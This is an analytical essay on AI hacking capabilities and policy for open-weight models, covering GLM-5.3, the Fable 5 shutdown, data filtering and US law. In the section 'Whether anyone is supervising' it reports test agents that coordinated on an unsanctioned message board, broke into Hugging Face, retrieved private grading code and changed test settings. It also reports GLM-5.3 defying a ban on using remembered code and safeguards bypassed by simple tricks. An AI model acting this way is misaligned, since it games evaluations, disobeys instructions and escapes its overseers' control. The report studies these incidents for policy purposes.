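AISI's first result comes from giving models five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert level. The second comes from simulated company networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. AISI thinks this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. At advertised prices, a full attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus. The simulated networks had no staff defending them, so real attacks on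 well-defended targets would be harder.

For most of 2025, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months between the best closed models and similar open-weight ones. It describes this gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar model without safeguards.

Suppose a closed model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and each month users install fixes for 15% of those that remain. After four months 522 flaws are still open, and after seven months 321. The extra three months would protect users from about 200 flaws. A delay of two weeks would leave 922 open.

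Fixes only help users who receive them, though, and they can also help attackers. The programmers of an open source browser such as Firefox often publish a fix in the code before they send users the update, so anyone can read the fix and work out what was wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to do this for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, and each exploit needed only one click from the victim. A long head start is therefore of limited use to people whose updates arrive late.

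### GLM-5.3

The first public test of these arguments for the models best at hacking came in August 2026. In April, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, by Anthropic's count.

On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next open-weight model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company deliberately trained this skill by having the model practise in controlled environments. Selected security firms got access first. Z.ai also said that it would keep the most sensitive functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly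 justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so he isn't a disinterested judge, but the delay does set a precedent.

Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the companies' most capable hacking models. It's hard to see what "trusted access" can protect once anyone can download the model and train away its refusals.

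Running GLM-5.3 takes substantial but obtainable hardware. The model has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, plus 20% for working memory, it needs about 384 GB of memory, which takes five H100 chips. Renting those would cost about $15 an hour.

On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, in Anthropic's own tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, while acknowledging that defenders could use the model too. They also cited a CAISI assessment from 17 September that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

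Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the comparison favors closed models in one respect. If Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse much more reliably, Anthropic's tricks would have failed more often, but an attacker with the weights could still have removed the refusals. The low score is therefore better evidence of how easily amateurs can misuse GLM-5.3 than of how safe Z.ai could have made it against experts.

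The security company Irregular independently tested GLM-5.3's published weights in 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). It moved between machines, repaired its own scripts and extracted the target data. Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress since GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

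Irregular also found that the model's memory of its training data may have inflated some high scores. In tests where the model had to find flaws planted in open source code, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when the testers forbade it. Memory may also have contributed to Z.ai's most publicised result, 84.5% on CyberGym, because that test involves finding known flaws. But Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, and memory can't explain the three completed attacks as easily.

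The best-known reply to the warnings came from Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models. In early October, more than a month after the release, he argued that little had visibly changed. He thought that even if Mythos had leaked in April, the result would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in danger. This is again an argument about time, since GLM-5.3 arrived nearly five months after Mythos and a leak would have brought the danger forward by about that long.

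Critical flaws in popular software were then disclosed in a wave that people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), writing on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. For example, to use one of Epoch's Firefox exploits, an attacker still has to get the victim to visit a malicious website.

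Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) listed recent incidents in *Cybersecurity Monday* at the end of November, including a $6.34 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and breaches at several software companies. They may be right that the public underestimates the change, but their list doesn't show that open-weight models caused it. Attackers could have used closed models, private ones or ordinary skill.

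It will be difficult to find out how much safety central control provides. The host of a closed model has a record when someone misuses it, but when someone misuses GLM-5.3 on rented chips, nobody has a record unless the attacker leaves traces. Publishing the weights also removes much of the evidence needed to answer Kapoor and colleagues' fourth question, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety.

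GLM-5.3's marginal risk over other open-weight models is easier to estimate. GLM-5.2 appeared in June. Kimi K3's weights followed about six weeks later, and CAISI found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 came about a month after Kimi K3. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private, defenders would have had a few more useful months, but another developer might have published something similar by the end of the year.

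### Fable 5

The June shutdown of Fable 5, two months before GLM-5.3, was the most dramatic example of central control. A US government directive on 12 June covered only foreign nationals, but within hours Anthropic shut the models down for all customers, including Americans, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which customers were foreign. The company objected to the directive but complied. Access returned around the beginning of July.

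This gives some support to the case for closed models. If Fable 5 had been helping someone build a weapon, the shutdown would have ended that help everywhere on the same day, which no order to Z.ai could do for GLM-5.3.

But the users had done nothing to justify the shutdown, and those outside the United States couldn't vote for the government that ordered it. A European city that sorted 200 benefit applications a day with Fable 5 would have had more than 2,000 waiting by the time access returned, unless it had another model ready. If it had switched in a hurry, its auditor's tests would not have applied to the new model. American defenders using Fable 5 to find flaws also lost access.

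Ars Technica suggested that Anthropic's own warnings may have led to the ban. If governments respond to a developer's warnings by shutting down its products, other developers will have a reason to say less about what their models can do.

A host can usually respond to misuse without taking the model away from everyone. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* argues that careful prompting might trick Fable 5 into one forbidden answer, but that it's much harder to hide a 32-step attack that uses 100 million tokens, which monitoring can catch. Saxe would therefore make strong closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, because defenders outnumber attackers and control the software under attack. He also wants American laboratories to publish more weights, so he sees monitored access as an advantage for defenders, not a substitute for open models.

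### Whether anyone is supervising

The case for central control assumes that developers control their own models. The July break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that they sometimes don't. It happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated were communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers.

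OpenAI's internal controls failed in other ways too. On 19 July, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change test settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recounts that some agents had also used an old wiki to communicate, and that others attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

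People disagree about what caused the incidents. Many AI safety researchers see them as a failure of alignment and fear that later models will hide such behaviour better. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty test environments that long-established cybersecurity standards could have prevented. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground. The two explanations are compatible, since a badly built test environment gives a model the opportunity to misbehave but doesn't explain why hundreds of agents took it.

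Either explanation counts against the view that closed models are supervised. OpenAI had the weights, the logs and the power to stop every agent, and still didn't prevent the attack. Filters on customers' requests didn't help because no customers were involved. Thallam suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents. Outsiders would then at least not have to wait for a victim or a developer to come forward.

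Publishing the weights would not have prevented the break-in either. If a model with the same tendencies were available to download, thousands of people could run it in environments less secure than OpenAI's, and nobody could withdraw it after the first incident.

METR also examined how well Anthropic supervises its models. The company had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In a review published in October, METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

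Anthropic withheld some of the evidence from the public version of its report. The withheld examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would therefore have had too much confidence in the monitoring, and METR could correct this only because Anthropic had shown it the withheld examples.

If METR is right, Anthropic's models are fairly safe because their capabilities are limited, and this protection will weaken as they improve. It also applies to today's open-weight models, which are even less capable. But Anthropic can improve its monitoring before its models become more dangerous, while the developer of an open-weight model can only change the next model it releases.

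### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

One safeguard that survives a model's release is keeping dangerous material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological weapons from a model's training data. Their software searched for suspicious terms and passed doubtful documents to a classifier. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

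The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models knew little about the dangerous topics and did as well as before on unrelated ones. The researchers then attacked them by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

That is impressive compared with refusal training, which attackers can remove with far less effort, but it still takes little computing. Training such a model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly nine hours on one H100 chip, for less than $30. An attacker would have more trouble finding that much useful text about biological weapons, and one who had it could also put it in the prompt instead of training on it.

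Rathi and Radford (2026) refined the method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They found that filtering worked better on larger models. For their largest model, which was still tiny by commercial standards, filtering was equivalent to cutting the computing used to learn medicine by a factor of about 7,000.

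Other researchers try to concentrate the dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues did this with biology knowledge in a small model. Restoring the deleted knowledge took an attacker seven times as many training steps as restoring it after ordinary unlearning. A developer could use this method to offer the full model to vetted biologists and publish a version with that part deleted. This is close to the modular training Amodei hopes for.

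Filtering training data is much less promising for hacking. Making a pathogen takes specialised knowledge that most users never need, but the knowledge required to repair programs also covers how they break. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3's hacking skill on purpose, partly so that defenders could use it, so the skill didn't come from a few bad documents.

### Controls on computers and exports

Governments can also work through the cloud companies that rent out chips, as MacCarthy's proposed ban would. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train powerful models. Such checks would restore a little of the host's power over large open-weight models, but they would miss attackers who buy their own chips or rent from a careless company abroad. Close monitoring would also defeat one of the main purposes of running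 a model privately, keeping sensitive data from other people.

US controls on selling advanced chips to China make it harder for Chinese companies to train and serve large models. They don't stop a finished model from spreading, because people can copy its weights without buying chips.

American rules have mostly not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced the first export controls on weights, for closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. US export rules generally don't cover published information, and this one exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. The United States was therefore able to cut foreigners off from Fable 5 in a day, while an American company that had published the same weights could have done little to stop foreigners from using them.

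China's draft export controls of October would restrict some releases of weights but not access through APIs. The controls might do more than any American rule to slow the spread of models like GLM-5.3. But Chinese officials would then decide which Chinese models the rest of the world could inspect and adapt, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Free speech and licences for weights

A US law that required developers to get a licence before publishing weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedents are challenges to 1990s rules that required a licence to export encryption software and treated posting it online as exporting it. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued so that he could publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that his source code was speech and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint,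 a rule that requires official permission before speaking, which courts rarely accept. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code deserves protection.

In 2001 a third court allowed more regulation, upholding an order that stopped a website from publishing a program for copying DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed.

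Weights are harder to regard as speech than source code is, because programmers read source code to learn how a method works, but nobody reads billions of numbers that way. Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. A possible counterargument is that researchers do learn from weights by analysing them, and that laboratories share their results by publishing them. No court has settled the question for a large language model.

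A narrow rule would probably have a better chance than a general licence. A law that blocked a model only after tests showed it could help someone make a pathogen would restrict few releases, and the government could point to a specific danger. A rule that made every developer wait for permission would be much more like the encryption licences.

The First Amendment doesn't protect Z.ai's decision to publish weights in China, but Americans may have a right to receive them. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If weights count as speech, an American researcher who wanted to examine Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could cite that case to challenge an order forcing US hosting sites to remove it.
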